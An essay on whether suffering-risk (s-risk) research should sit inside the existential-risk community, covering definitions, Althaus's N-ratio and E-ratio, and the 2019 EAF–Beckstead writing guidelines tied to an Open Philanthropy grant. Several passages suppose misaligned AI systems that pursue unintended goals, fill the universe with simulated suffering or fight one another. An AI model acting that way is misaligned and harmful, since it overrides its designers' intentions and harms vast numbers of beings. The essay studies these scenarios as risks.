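# Should research on suffering risks sit inside the existential-risk community or stand as a separate field?

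## What s-risks are and why their place is disputed

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Newer definitions add that the suffering must be significant relative to expected future suffering. Researchers' examples mostly involve technology that does not exist yet. They include an AI system that runs enormous numbers of simulated minds in misery, a dictatorship that settles space and never falls, and an industry far larger than factory farming and just as careless of its victims. A few dozen people study these risks. Most work close to the existential-risk community, the researchers, funders and organisations that try to prevent human extinction and other permanent catastrophes, especially from AI. Much of that community has ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out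 how to do the most good.

Whether s-risk research belongs inside the existential-risk community depends partly on practical questions of money and jobs, and partly on definitions that people in the field have not settled.

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition covers a virus that kills everyone, but also a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people survived.

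### Are s-risks a kind of existential risk?

Max Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks are existential risks. He worked for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small group that studied s-risks, and made the case in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. FRI published the talk as *S-risks*. Daniel started from the older definition in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

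Daniel also followed Bostrom in sorting risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many individuals an event affects: one person, a region, everyone alive, or everyone alive plus all later generations. Severity is how bad the event is for each of them. A fatal car crash has terminal severity but only personal scope. Lifelong torture without hope of escape has the same scope and, Daniel suggested, greater severity. On a common view, the life of a chicken in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring the bird into existence.

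Human extinction ranks high in both scope and severity, since it would remove everything valuable from all future generations. Daniel ranked s-risks higher still, because their scope could include all sentient life in the universe and they would add a great deal of what is bad as well as remove what is good. He described them as roughly as severe as factory farming, but larger in scope. He classed s-risks as existential risks, and as the worst of them, because such an outcome would clearly curtail the potential of life from Earth.

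*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, takes the same position. This wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, gives an example of each of four outcomes: extinction with or without astronomical suffering, and survival with or without it. All four examples involve a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its designers did not intend.

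| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | The AI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **No astronomical suffering** | The AI wipes out humans | The AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without causing immense suffering |

Extinction (the top left cell) may not end suffering if whatever replaces humanity can create minds of its own.

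All four cells of the table lie inside existential risk, so it has no place for an s-risk that isn't an existential catastrophe. Something worse than extinction in scope and severity is an existential catastrophe only if the outcome as a whole is bad. The Foundational Research Institute conceded this in June 2019, when it revised a passage of Daniel's published talk. If one quarter of a universe were full of suffering and three quarters were full of happiness, an s-risk would have come true, because the suffering would be on a cosmic scale. But someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this universe as humanity's potential fulfilled, and therefore not as an existential catastrophe.

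The philosopher Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), describes s-risks and existential risks as partly overlapping. Some s-risks are existential risks and some are not, Knutsson (2019) wrote, and some existential risks are not s-risks. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) noted that people who study s-risks generally count mixed outcomes among them if the outcomes contain vast severe suffering. He uses the word "purported" because calling something a risk already implies that it is bad. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, so he does not grant that failing to create it would be a disaster.

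Knutsson is right on the logical point, and FRI's own revision supports him. Daniel's classification still works for the most obvious futures, such as a universe containing only misery. It fails for futures that contain both happiness and suffering, where the answer depends on how one weighs the two. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* makes the same observation about existential catastrophes in general, which is that whether a scenario qualifies depends on the moral theory of the person judging it.

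### The objection to "lost potential"

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, treat that dependence as a fault in the whole field. Bostrom's definition and its successors measure a catastrophe by how much future value it prevents. They argue that any such definition ties the field to the values of one group, which they trace to three beliefs: total utilitarianism (the best world has the largest sum of well-being, and adding happy people counts), transhumanism (humans should explore enhanced or posthuman ways of living) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now). They think few people hold all three, and cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers identified even with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

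Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is technological standstill. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore fall into the same category as one that died in a nuclear war next year. They expect most people to find this odd. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more neutrally, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and proposes that humanity make itself safe before reflecting on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential without first saying what it consists of.

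Cremer and Kemp would separate four inquiries now grouped under the word "existential": the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the study of what causes global catastrophes, and the study of what could cause extinction. S-risk research would not fit neatly into any one of them, because it involves both the ethical question of which futures are terrible and the risk analysis of how AI might produce them.

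The objection applies less strongly to s-risks than to existential risk as a whole. Cremer and Kemp suggest that specifying dystopias that most theories of value reject would be an easier first step than agreeing on humanity's potential. Extreme suffering on a vast scale is about as good an example of such a dystopia as any. David Althaus, another FRI researcher, thought it plausible that far more possible futures would look extremely bad to nearly everyone than would look extremely good to nearly everyone. A field that starts from severe suffering may therefore attract wider moral agreement than one that starts from lost potential. It loses that advantage when a future also contains enough happiness to weigh against the suffering.

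### N-ratio and E-ratio

Althaus proposed a way of splitting this disagreement into a moral part and a factual part. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018), he described two numbers. A person's N-ratio, for "normative", is the weight that person puts on reducing suffering compared with increasing happiness. Someone with an N-ratio of 100 thinks suffering matters a hundred times as much. The E-ratio, for "expected", is how much happiness the person expects in the future for each unit of suffering. (Althaus speaks more generally of goods and bads, since most people also care about things such as love, knowledge and injustice.)

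If we expect the future to contain one unit of suffering and E units of happiness, and a unit of suffering counts N times as much as a unit of happiness, then the future is worth E − N.

Suppose Ada expects the future to hold ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering, and she gives suffering three times the weight of happiness. She then values the future at 10 − 3 = 7. Boris accepts her forecast but gives suffering a hundred times the weight, so he gets 10 − 100 = −90. Carla shares Ada's weights but expects only two units of happiness for every unit of suffering, so she gets 2 − 3 = −1. Better evidence might bring Ada and Carla together, since they disagree only about the forecast, but Ada and Boris could agree on every fact about the future and still want different things done.

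Althaus suggests a rule of thumb by which the further E exceeds N, the more a person should favour work that mainly prevents extinction. The further N exceeds E, the more attractive it becomes to reduce s-risks or improve the future in other ways that don't change its probability.

He called this reasoning "rather simplistic", and the sign of E − N does not settle what anyone should work on. Suppose Ada can fund one of two projects. One would raise the chance of human survival by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × 7 = 0.07 to her. The other would cut expected suffering by 5 per cent in the futures where humanity survives. If survival has a 90 per cent chance, that is worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.135, almost twice as much. On these made-up numbers, Ada should fund the work on suffering even though she is an optimist with moderate values. The choice depends on how much difference the next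 project makes, which in turn depends on how tractable the problem is and how many people already work on it. Althaus adds comparative advantage, the value of keeping options open, and moral trade, in which people with different values compromise so that each does better by their own values. He also points out that neither camp's standard project is necessarily the best one. Ada might do more good by making the very best futures more likely, and Boris by improving the future in ways that have little to do with s-risks.

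Boris's −90 also does not mean that he should welcome extinction. Tobias Baumann, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a research organisation founded in 2020, lists that inference among the common misconceptions about suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness. In an online Q&A held while CRS was still new, Baumann said that such views do not imply dangerous conclusions about destroying the world, and that many of them are far milder than their reputation.

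Happiness and suffering have no natural unit, as Althaus says, so an N-ratio means little until one specifies which happiness and which suffering. He suggested estimating it with thought experiments, such as asking people for the smallest X at which they would create a world where X people live in a kind and wise utopia while 100 others suffer extremely. A higher answer suggests a higher N-ratio, but answers will vary with the wording and the type of suffering. Someone might demand many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression for a single good hour. Althaus wanted to put thirty such dilemmas to a few hundred effective altruists to see whether those who gave high answers to some also gave high answers to the rest. If they did not, that would count against the idea of one general N-ratio.

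### Moral or factual disagreement?

Answering a question in his session, Baumann said that values and factual beliefs both play a significant role in dividing people who put s-risks first from people who put existential risks first. He guessed that values play the larger role, because people agree somewhat more about the facts. He said many people who prioritise suffering accept some of the arguments for optimism about the future, but not the claim that happiness will exceed suffering a million to one. If he combined his own factual beliefs with the values of William MacAskill, a leading philosopher of effective altruism, he thought s-risks would probably no longer be a top priority, though they would still deserve some concern.

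This is one person's impression of his colleagues, and some of the factual disagreement is explicit. In *‘S-risks’*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself, and ranks s-risks lower partly for this reason. Daniel had argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI. But the two are estimating different things. 80,000 Hours also thinks the future will very likely contain suffering, potentially far more than all of history. Its low estimate covers only outcomes so bad that extinction would be better, and deciding which outcomes those are requires something like an N-ratio. Part of the apparent disagreement about probability is therefore moral, which lends Baumann's guess a little support.

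If he is right, joint research will not bring the two groups to the same priorities, however good it is. They could still share methods, staff and results.

Baumann added that he had come to see "x-risk vs s-risk" as perhaps a false dichotomy, despite having written much on s-risks. He thought there were many more ways to improve the long-term future than the contrast suggests, and he wanted to look for those that are good on a wide range of views. A commenter in the same discussion made the narrower complaint that s-risks and existential risks overlap too much to serve as opposites, and that comparing s-risks with extinction risks would be cleaner. That seems correct, since much of the apparent rivalry is between preventing extinction and preventing the worst kinds of survival.

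### Where the work overlaps

The case for keeping the two kinds of research together is mainly that both study advanced AI. Daniel described three ways astronomical suffering could arise without anyone wanting it. People might create the first sentient AI systems in great numbers and fail to notice that they suffer, because the systems cannot communicate in language. A powerful AI with a goal indifferent to suffering might cause it as a means to that goal, for instance by running simulations of sentient beings to learn something useful. And agents competing for resources might harm one another in a conflict even though they all dislike suffering. None of this requires technology beyond what AI risk researchers already consider. Daniel concluded that some existing work on AI safety and AI policy reduces both extinction risk and s-risk.

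Other work helps with only extinction risk or only s-risks. Daniel's toy example is a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts itself down within a thousand years. This would do little against extinction, since the AI would have time to kill everyone first, but it would rule out suffering that lasts for ages. Disaster shelters make survival more likely but leave the character of the surviving future roughly unchanged. 80,000 Hours likewise holds that only some of the AI work it recommends bears directly on s-risks, and singles out research on how AI systems interact with one another and with humans.

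Knutsson worries that measures against one risk can increase another. He wants efforts to prevent extinction, or to ensure that good things come into being, to generally also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least not increase it. Drawing on the ethics of risk, he argues that speeding a badly injured person to hospital can be right even though it endangers pedestrians a little, but that driving the same way to make somebody's pleasure more intense would be unjustifiable. He calls a benefit "pure" if it does not reduce anything bad, and argues that exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent, for someone else's pure benefit, is especially hard to defend.

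This is a strong argument against risking suffering to fill the universe with new happy people. It is a weaker argument against preventing extinction, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would also harm people now alive, and preventing it would spare them that harm rather than give them a pure benefit. The existential-risk community could also accept Knutsson's examples of safe choices, which are moral improvement and the prevention of conflict. The hard cases are measures that make survival more likely but do nothing to shape the quality of what survives.

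### Origins to 2018

Research on suffering risks and research on existential risks started from different worries. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field of existential risk studies to the past two decades. A transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook shaped its first wave. The second, closely associated with effective altruism, grew out of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

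Research on s-risks goes back to Brian Tomasik's personal website. He posted a collection of essays on utilitarianism there in June 2006, according to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. He recalls in Essays on Reducing Suffering's *history of this website* that until 2006 he was a very ordinary utilitarian who thought it important to create new happiness. That year, the writings of David Pearce and a friend's conviction that happiness cannot outweigh extreme suffering changed his mind. He renamed the site "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008.

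In July 2013 Tomasik, by then a software engineer at Microsoft, helped start FRI and ran a Facebook poll to find it a name. FRI was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all the work in 2013 and the institute had no expenses. In 2014 it spent $28,422.

The institute seems to have collaborated little with the existential-risk side before 2018. Daniel said in 2017 that, as far as he knew, FRI was the only organisation in effective altruism explicitly focused on s-risks. He credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the best-known existential-risk centres, with research that arguably reduced s-risks too, but he mentioned no joint project with either. He also complained that people equated existential risk with extinction risk. His talk is weak evidence about collaboration,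 since it was an introduction to the subject and he had little reason to list joint projects. Still, he was speaking at the movement's own conference, and he ended by asking people with different priorities to compare their views of the future and agree on how to handle disagreements.

The field was still tiny five years later, in 2022, when 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks.

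### Three arrangements and five tests

One option for a group this small is to work inside the existential-risk community, sharing its funders and conferences and, where possible, working on the same problems. In his talk, Daniel expected something like this, with people pursuing different priorities within one community.

Alternatively, they can set up a separate organisation in the same movement, with its own board, donors and research agenda, and still draw readers and recruits from the movement. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was FRI's parent body. A commenter on *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020* thought that two organisations might be best, one studying s-risks with an emphasis on moral uncertainty and the other emphasising suffering-focused views.

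The most independent option is a field with its own funders and venues, where researchers could build careers without money or approval from people who work on extinction. Knutsson's 2025 article in an academic journal on ethics and emerging technologies shows that a single author can publish outside the movement. A field would need many such authors and funding for their work.

We can compare the two arrangements by their effects on s-risk research's money, staff, ideas, influence on AI developers and freedom to publish. Money is the easiest to count, and the comparison should cover how much arrives, from how many sources, and what happens when the largest donor leaves. An arrangement helps with staff if able people join and keep working on s-risks, since organizations in a large neighbouring field can hire people away as easily as they can supply them. It helps with ideas if s-risk researchers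 learn something they can use or others take up something they invented. Influence on AI developers means that companies change how they build, test or deploy their systems; friendly meetings alone don't count. Freedom to publish means researchers can say publicly that the future may be bad on balance, or that preventing extinction may not come first, without risking a grant or a job.

A single decision can help in one of these places and do harm in another. For example, a large grant may pay for three researchers but make all three more cautious about what they write. Any gain must also be measured against what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher at an s-risk organisation publishes a useful paper on AI safety, that is a benefit of the organisation's place in the community only if the paper would otherwise have been worse, later or unread.

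## The 2019 writing guidelines and the one-million-dollar grant

In July 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded $1 million over two years to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), FRI's parent body. In the months before, EAF and Nick Beckstead, an officer at Open Philanthropy, had each written guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future. EAF's were for authors mainly concerned with suffering, and Beckstead's were for authors mainly concerned with existential risk. Both documents circulated privately at first. Simon Knutsson ended his affiliation with FRI over the guidelines and publicly suggested that the grant had helped to silence an opinion.

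| 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | EAF writes the first version of its guidelines |
| 3 July | Beckstead makes the last update to his |
| 18 July | Stefan Torges, co-director of EAF, sends both documents to Knutsson |
| 29 July | Knutsson proposes that FRI remove him from its website |
| July (day unknown) | Open Philanthropy awards the grant |
| 10 September | EAF makes the last update to its guidelines |
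| 16 October | Knutsson publishes his essay |
| 31 October to 8 November | Knutsson questions Open Philanthropy and EAF, and gets no answers of substance |
| Winter | EAF publishes both sets of guidelines |

### EAF's advice to suffering-focused authors

*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) covered all public communication, from social media and meetups to books and scholarly articles. Its main advice was to write about practical ways of reducing s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". EAF asked writers to check before publishing whether any reader could conclude that it might be good to cause human extinction or to disrupt efforts to prevent it, and to allow for people garbling the argument as they pass it on. If such ideas were at the core of a text, EAF encouraged the writer to reconsider publishing it. Researchers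 could still share it privately, as EAF had done with some of its own material.

EAF encouraged authors who wanted to discuss the fundamental questions anyway to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own position, and to mention where appropriate that many effective altruists accept those arguments. It suggested texts to cite, including Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future and work by Bostrom, MacAskill and the researcher Carl Shulman. It also wanted authors to describe suffering graphically only where the argument needs it.

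EAF's reasoning starts from three beliefs that it considered dangerous in combination, and which it abbreviated as NNT:

- **Negative future:** the future will probably contain more that is bad than good.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** one should always maximise expected value from one's own narrow perspective, even against common-sense rules and the values of most other people.
- **Taking ideas seriously:** one should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

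Someone who is pessimistic about the future, takes ideas very seriously and is willing to act unilaterally might decide to sabotage efforts to prevent extinction, or do something worse. A pessimist who respects ordinary morality is not a threat, and neither is a fanatic who expects a wonderful future and so has no wish to end it. EAF already argued against unilateralism, and it did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which it regarded as a core idea of effective altruism. The remaining concern was pessimism, which EAF's own publications might spread.

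Vollmer and his co-authors thought that violence of this kind would harm their own cause as well as other people. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. Mistrust alone could shut s-risk researchers out of AI alignment research networks and make it much harder to recruit people or attract large donors. EAF expected careful writing to build trust and lead to regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to large donors and talented recruits.

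This is a good argument for condemning violence but a weaker one for avoiding pessimism. EAF knew of no case of such aggression, and it didn't estimate how likely one was or how much its advice would reduce that likelihood. The downside of the advice is easier to see, because s-risk researchers have particular reason to study whether the future will be bad overall, and open publication is the usual way to test an answer.

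The guidelines also state that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. The best case for s-risk work would then rest on strong moral assumptions, or on how few people do it. This fits Baumann's guess that the two groups differ more in their values than in their factual beliefs. But if these researchers have followed EAF's advice to leave out the pessimistic case, an outsider cannot check what they expect by reading their publications.

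### Beckstead's advice to existential-risk authors

Beckstead wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) mainly for organisations within effective altruism. Five of them endorsed it: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman endorsed it as individuals. EAF had also hoped to reach the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both at Oxford University, but neither is listed as an endorser. In a message to Knutsson, Torges mentioned reservations at the Global Priorities Institute and compared them with the discomfort an academic might feel about endorsing such a text.

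Beckstead asked authors to acknowledge that humanity could avoid extinction and still end up with a very poor future, perhaps one with a great deal of suffering. The possible causes he gave included failures of AI alignment, conflict between advanced AI systems, and a single world power with bad principles. He also asked authors not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He wanted them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable to bring many flourishing future generations into existence, or that future lives will be good on average.

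Beckstead explained that one recommendation is in bold because it was especially important to EAF. It is that authors should, where appropriate, mention ideas for reducing astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment designed to limit harm. His conditions were that the author is comfortable mentioning them and thinks it plausibly helpful, the audience is open to unusual ideas, and the author follows EAF's guidelines when doing so.

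Both documents put truth above cooperation when the two conflict. Vollmer and colleagues told authors to side with honesty and not to lie or distort their views. Beckstead told his readers to side with "promoting the truth". He said it would be going too far to treat ideas as more plausible than one thinks they are, discuss hypotheses that do not deserve it, cite work that lacks merit, or support unpromising proposals.

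Beckstead's version therefore guards against existential-risk authors overstating the case for s-risks. EAF's version guards against suffering-focused authors saying anything false, but it allows them to leave things out. A researcher who believes that the future will be bad can follow EAF's advice and write only about practical measures. If twenty researchers do the same, the literature as a whole misrepresents what they believe, even though each article is honest.

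### Compromise between value systems

EAF presented the two documents as a bargain that would benefit both sides. The idea was older, and both reading lists include Brian Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) and Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015). EAF's list adds Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). The idea is that people with different values can trade much as people with different tastes do, with each side giving up something that matters little to it but a lot to the other. If they fight for control instead, they use up resources and the loser may get nothing.

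Suppose Boris, the pessimist from the earlier example, plans an essay arguing that the future will be bad. The essay is worth 2 points by his values and does 10 points of harm by those of Ada, the optimist. Ada is writing an introduction to longtermism. A chapter on s-risks would take her 1 point of effort and be worth 5 points to Boris. If he drops the essay and she writes the chapter, Boris gains 5 − 2 = 3 points and Ada gains 10 − 1 = 9, each on their own scale, without either changing their mind.

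The bargain works only if both keep to it and each gets something that would not have happened anyway. If Ada would have written the chapter regardless, Boris gives up his essay for nothing and ends up 2 points worse off than if he had never negotiated, though to an outsider this looks the same as a bargain that worked.

Two donors who disagree about ethics can agree to fund a project they both like without obscuring what either believes. An agreement about what to say in public is riskier, because other people rely on what researchers say to learn about the subject. Knutsson recalls that some years before 2019, if he remembers correctly, the FRI researcher Lukas Gloor and MacAskill discussed a compromise in which effective altruists would treat suffering as two or perhaps three times as important as happiness. This would have set what Althaus calls an N-ratio. Knutsson did not know whether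 they ever agreed on one, and thought that nobody should make such agreements behind the scenes.

### Knutsson's account

Knutsson, who by 2019 was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, gave his account in the essay *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*. He saw the two sets of guidelines as a pair, and reports that EAF's managers privately encouraged people to follow EAF's guidelines. He understood these to be binding on anyone EAF employed or funded. He also writes that he was told, in effect, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.

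The essay quotes the message that Torges sent with the documents on 18 July. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and accepted that EAF would do less to promote pessimism about the future and s-risks. In return, he expected more widely read texts to take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important 80,000 Hours content and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to a research retreat that EAF hosted in May.

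Eight days later, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. A standard objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, is that it would support destroying the world. Knutsson answers in the paper that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it seems to support killing everyone and replacing them with other beings if that would increase total well-being. He declined to change the title or abstract, and Torges dropped the matter.

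Knutsson describes two other incidents. In September 2019, Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other co-director, told him he had spoken with someone who was about to post a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post quoted Knutsson's paper, and Vollmer said he might have discouraged it if the author had framed it in terms of "world destruction". Torges also contacted a philosophy professor who had announced a seminar on whether it is reasonable to believe that extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges said to the professor. He would not have objected to a warning about extremists, but he feared an attempt to get academics to edit their work.

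The essay gives one side of a dispute, and the messages it quotes are stronger evidence than its guesses about motives. Knutsson says that he had not carried out an investigation, and that he published without first asking many of the people he criticised, partly because he feared for his safety. He also says he does not accuse anyone at EAF or FRI of malice, and describes Torges as a nice person who wants to help those who suffer.

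He doubts that fear of violence was the only motive. He argues that the philosophers who wrote or endorsed Beckstead's document have promoted forms of consequentialism, which critics have long objected can justify killing for a better outcome. He asks why pessimistic ideas were singled out if the concern was dangerous ideas in general.

Beckstead's document addresses part of this. He warned his own side that naive consequentialism and unilateral thinking can cause direct harm, and he recommended texts that argue against both. But Knutsson is right that the treatment was unequal in one respect. Beckstead did not advise existential-risk authors to write less about how good the future could be, although someone who expects an astronomically good future and holds the other two beliefs on EAF's list might do terrible things to protect it.

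Knutsson then sent the foundation questions, which he published in *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* (2019). He asked whether the grant had depended, explicitly or implicitly, on EAF writing its guidelines, whether Beckstead had influenced their content, and whether the foundation had tried to influence what other grant recipients say about ethics. A communications officer replied that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its public grant page. Knutsson also sent Torges similar questions, published in *Message exchange with EAF* (2019), including whether anyone outside EAF had expressed opinions on the recommended texts. Torges first said that he couldn't share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson didn't have permission to publish the replies, so only his summaries are public.

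### Did the grant depend on the guidelines?

The grant page to which the foundation referred Knutsson, Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation*, lists Beckstead and Claire Zabel as the grant's two investigators. Open Philanthropy states there that it shares the value of preventing suffering, but that work as speculative and suffering-focused as EAF's could be counterproductive if it isn't communicated carefully. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work so far. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and others in the field to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. The foundation counted the grant as support for the effective altruism community.

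EAF made the connection from its side as well. In its review of 2019, it wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase interest in s-risks among major funders, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. It also stated openly that it had worked with Beckstead on the guidelines. His hand is visible in EAF's text, which credits him with a set of examples showing which acts count as unacceptable violence. (Robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a good cause is one. A charity director who lies to donors does wrong but falls outside the rule, because the lie is not violent.)

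Both parties publicly linked the money with cooperative communication, but nobody has established whether the grant depended on the guidelines. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without them, but this is his tentative interpretation of a private conversation. It is also unknown whether Open Philanthropy asked for the guidelines, whether they affected the size of the grant, and whether Beckstead wanted EAF to recommend his dissertation.

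EAF wrote the first version of the guidelines about four months before the award. That timing is consistent with a condition that the foundation set early on, an attempt by EAF to win over a hesitant donor, or a project that EAF would have carried out anyway. EAF held that many of its recommendations were worth following even if the other side did not cooperate.

A formal condition may matter less than Knutsson's questions suggest. Open Philanthropy had said publicly what kind of work it wanted to encourage, and an organisation that hopes for another grant has reason to do that work even without a contract. Spread evenly over two years, the grant would have covered about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000. Because so much money was involved, and the same person assessed the grant and wrote the companion guidelines, EAF and Open Philanthropy should have published both documents at the start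 so that readers and donors could judge for themselves.

EAF admitted some of this in its review. It said it should have asked for feedback on the guidelines more systematically, and that its failure to do so had left some people in its network dissatisfied. It had planned only a general update at the end of the year, but concluded that publishing the full text sooner would have been worth the time.

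EAF also said it had wanted an agreement because it thought that its work on s-risks had received less engagement as a result of the two groups collaborating so little before 2018. In response to feedback from other members of the community, it had moved away from public moral advocacy and towards research on reducing s-risks, which it said it considered more pressing anyway. If so, EAF sacrificed rather little by agreeing to the guidelines, since it already wanted to do less of what it was asked to give up. The guidelines were a greater burden on people like Knutsson, whose work consisted of making the moral arguments.

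### Was the exchange uneven?

When EAF published its plans for 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the trade looked unequal. The commenter argued that classical utilitarians should already think astronomical suffering would be terrible, so mentioning it is a small concession for them, whereas suffering-focused authors had to cite arguments against their own moral views and present their arguments against other people's views more gently.

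EAF replied that the two documents were fairly similar. Both recommended that authors represent their own views honestly and mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter to the other side. EAF said that balanced arguments are more convincing to effective altruists, and that its recent workshops and drafts had drawn far more engagement than its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics. It was less sure that the same held outside the movement. It said that most of the people it had consulted were in favour, and that it would adjust or drop the guidelines if they did not work. The commenter still saw a difference in how each side dealt with the other's concerns, but accepted that the arrangement might still be fair.

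The part of the objection about how much each side gave up is not convincing, because in a good trade each side gives what it can easily give, as Ada does with her chapter. It would be more worrying if existential-risk authors had only promised what they would have done anyway. Torges's message shows that EAF got to comment on Ord's book and on 80,000 Hours content, but not what changed as a result. Several endorsers also already had their own reasons to care about bad futures without extinction.

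The objection is stronger on ethics. Beckstead did ask existential-risk authors to state moral assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, which partly supports EAF's reply. He also asked them to make room for the other side's practical concerns. But he did not ask them to present the best arguments for suffering-focused ethics, or to mention how many people accept those arguments. EAF asked its own authors to do both for the opposing view.

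How much this matters depends on what s-risk research is for. Someone who mainly wants AI researchers to work on preventing s-risks has reason to welcome the exchange, since those researchers can help without changing their values, but someone who wants more people to adopt suffering-focused ethics has reason to regret it. The commenter thought that playing down the moral view might attract staff and donors to s-risk work but would be a loss for anyone who considered promoting the view important, and so suggested having two organisations. People were already discussing a second group to argue for the ethics, and the Center for Reducing Suffering soon took up both kinds of work.

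In the same discussion, the commenter asked whether people could still argue publicly against working on extinction risk, and whether they could argue for voluntary human extinction. EAF replied that the first seemed fine. It said the second might inspire riskier content, and that a lot would depend on framing and context. This reply was more permissive than the written guidelines, which recommended leaving out an obvious reason for working less on preventing extinction, namely that the future may be bad overall. A researcher who relied on the guidelines alone, or whose salary came from EAF, could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to say nothing.

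### A narrower definition of s-risk

As part of the same effort, EAF was redefining its central term, "s-risk". It said in its September guidelines that the new definition would focus on the outcomes with the highest expected badness. Vollmer and colleagues compared this with the term "existential risk", which covers drastic losses of humanity's potential but not small ones. They hoped to finish the definition by the end of 2019 and asked anyone planning to write about s-risks to contact them.

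The older definition required only that the amount of suffering be astronomical. Even minor troubles add up to that much in a civilisation that fills a galaxy, so a utopia of trillions of happy people with occasional headaches would count as an s-risk.

A former CLR researcher who took part in the change later gave two reasons for it. First, using "s-risk" for scenarios that nobody would treat as a practical priority makes s-risks in general seem unimportant. Second, calling the utopia with headaches an s-risk suggests that someone ought to prevent the whole utopia, which EAF's researchers had never meant. Readers had told them over the years that this suggestion was off-putting, and the guidelines were supposed to avoid such misunderstandings.

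The newer test, significance relative to expected future suffering, excludes the utopia. Suppose all possible futures contain an expected total of 1,000 units of suffering. The utopia with headaches has a 10 per cent probability and would contain 20 units, so it contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, which is negligible. A war between AI systems has a 0.1 per cent probability but would cause 400,000 units. It qualifies because it contributes 0.001 × 400,000 = 400 units, or 40 per cent of the total.

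The change has two drawbacks. Deciding whether a scenario is an s-risk now requires some estimate of the suffering in all the others, and people's estimates differ enormously. The former CLR researcher conceded that the definition would not survive close scrutiny but defended it as a useful pointer. The change also makes s-risks a top priority for suffering-focused longtermists almost by definition, provided that something can be done about them, so their importance is no longer a separate finding.

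The new wording also doesn't settle whether every s-risk is an existential risk, because mixed futures like the one in FRI's revision of Daniel's talk can still qualify. But it is an improvement because it directs attention to the scenarios that s-risk researchers actually worry about. It came partly from listening to people who did not share their values. Being close to the larger community therefore helped the researchers improve their ideas, although critics could have made the same point to a separate field.

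### The postponed reassessment

EAF had promised to weigh the costs and benefits of the guidelines at the end of 2020. By then it had merged its s-risk work under the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR postponed the evaluation by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. During 2021, it talked to staff at Open Philanthropy and decided to extend its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021). It had not been able to give the evaluation as much attention as it wanted and planned a more thorough effort for 2022.

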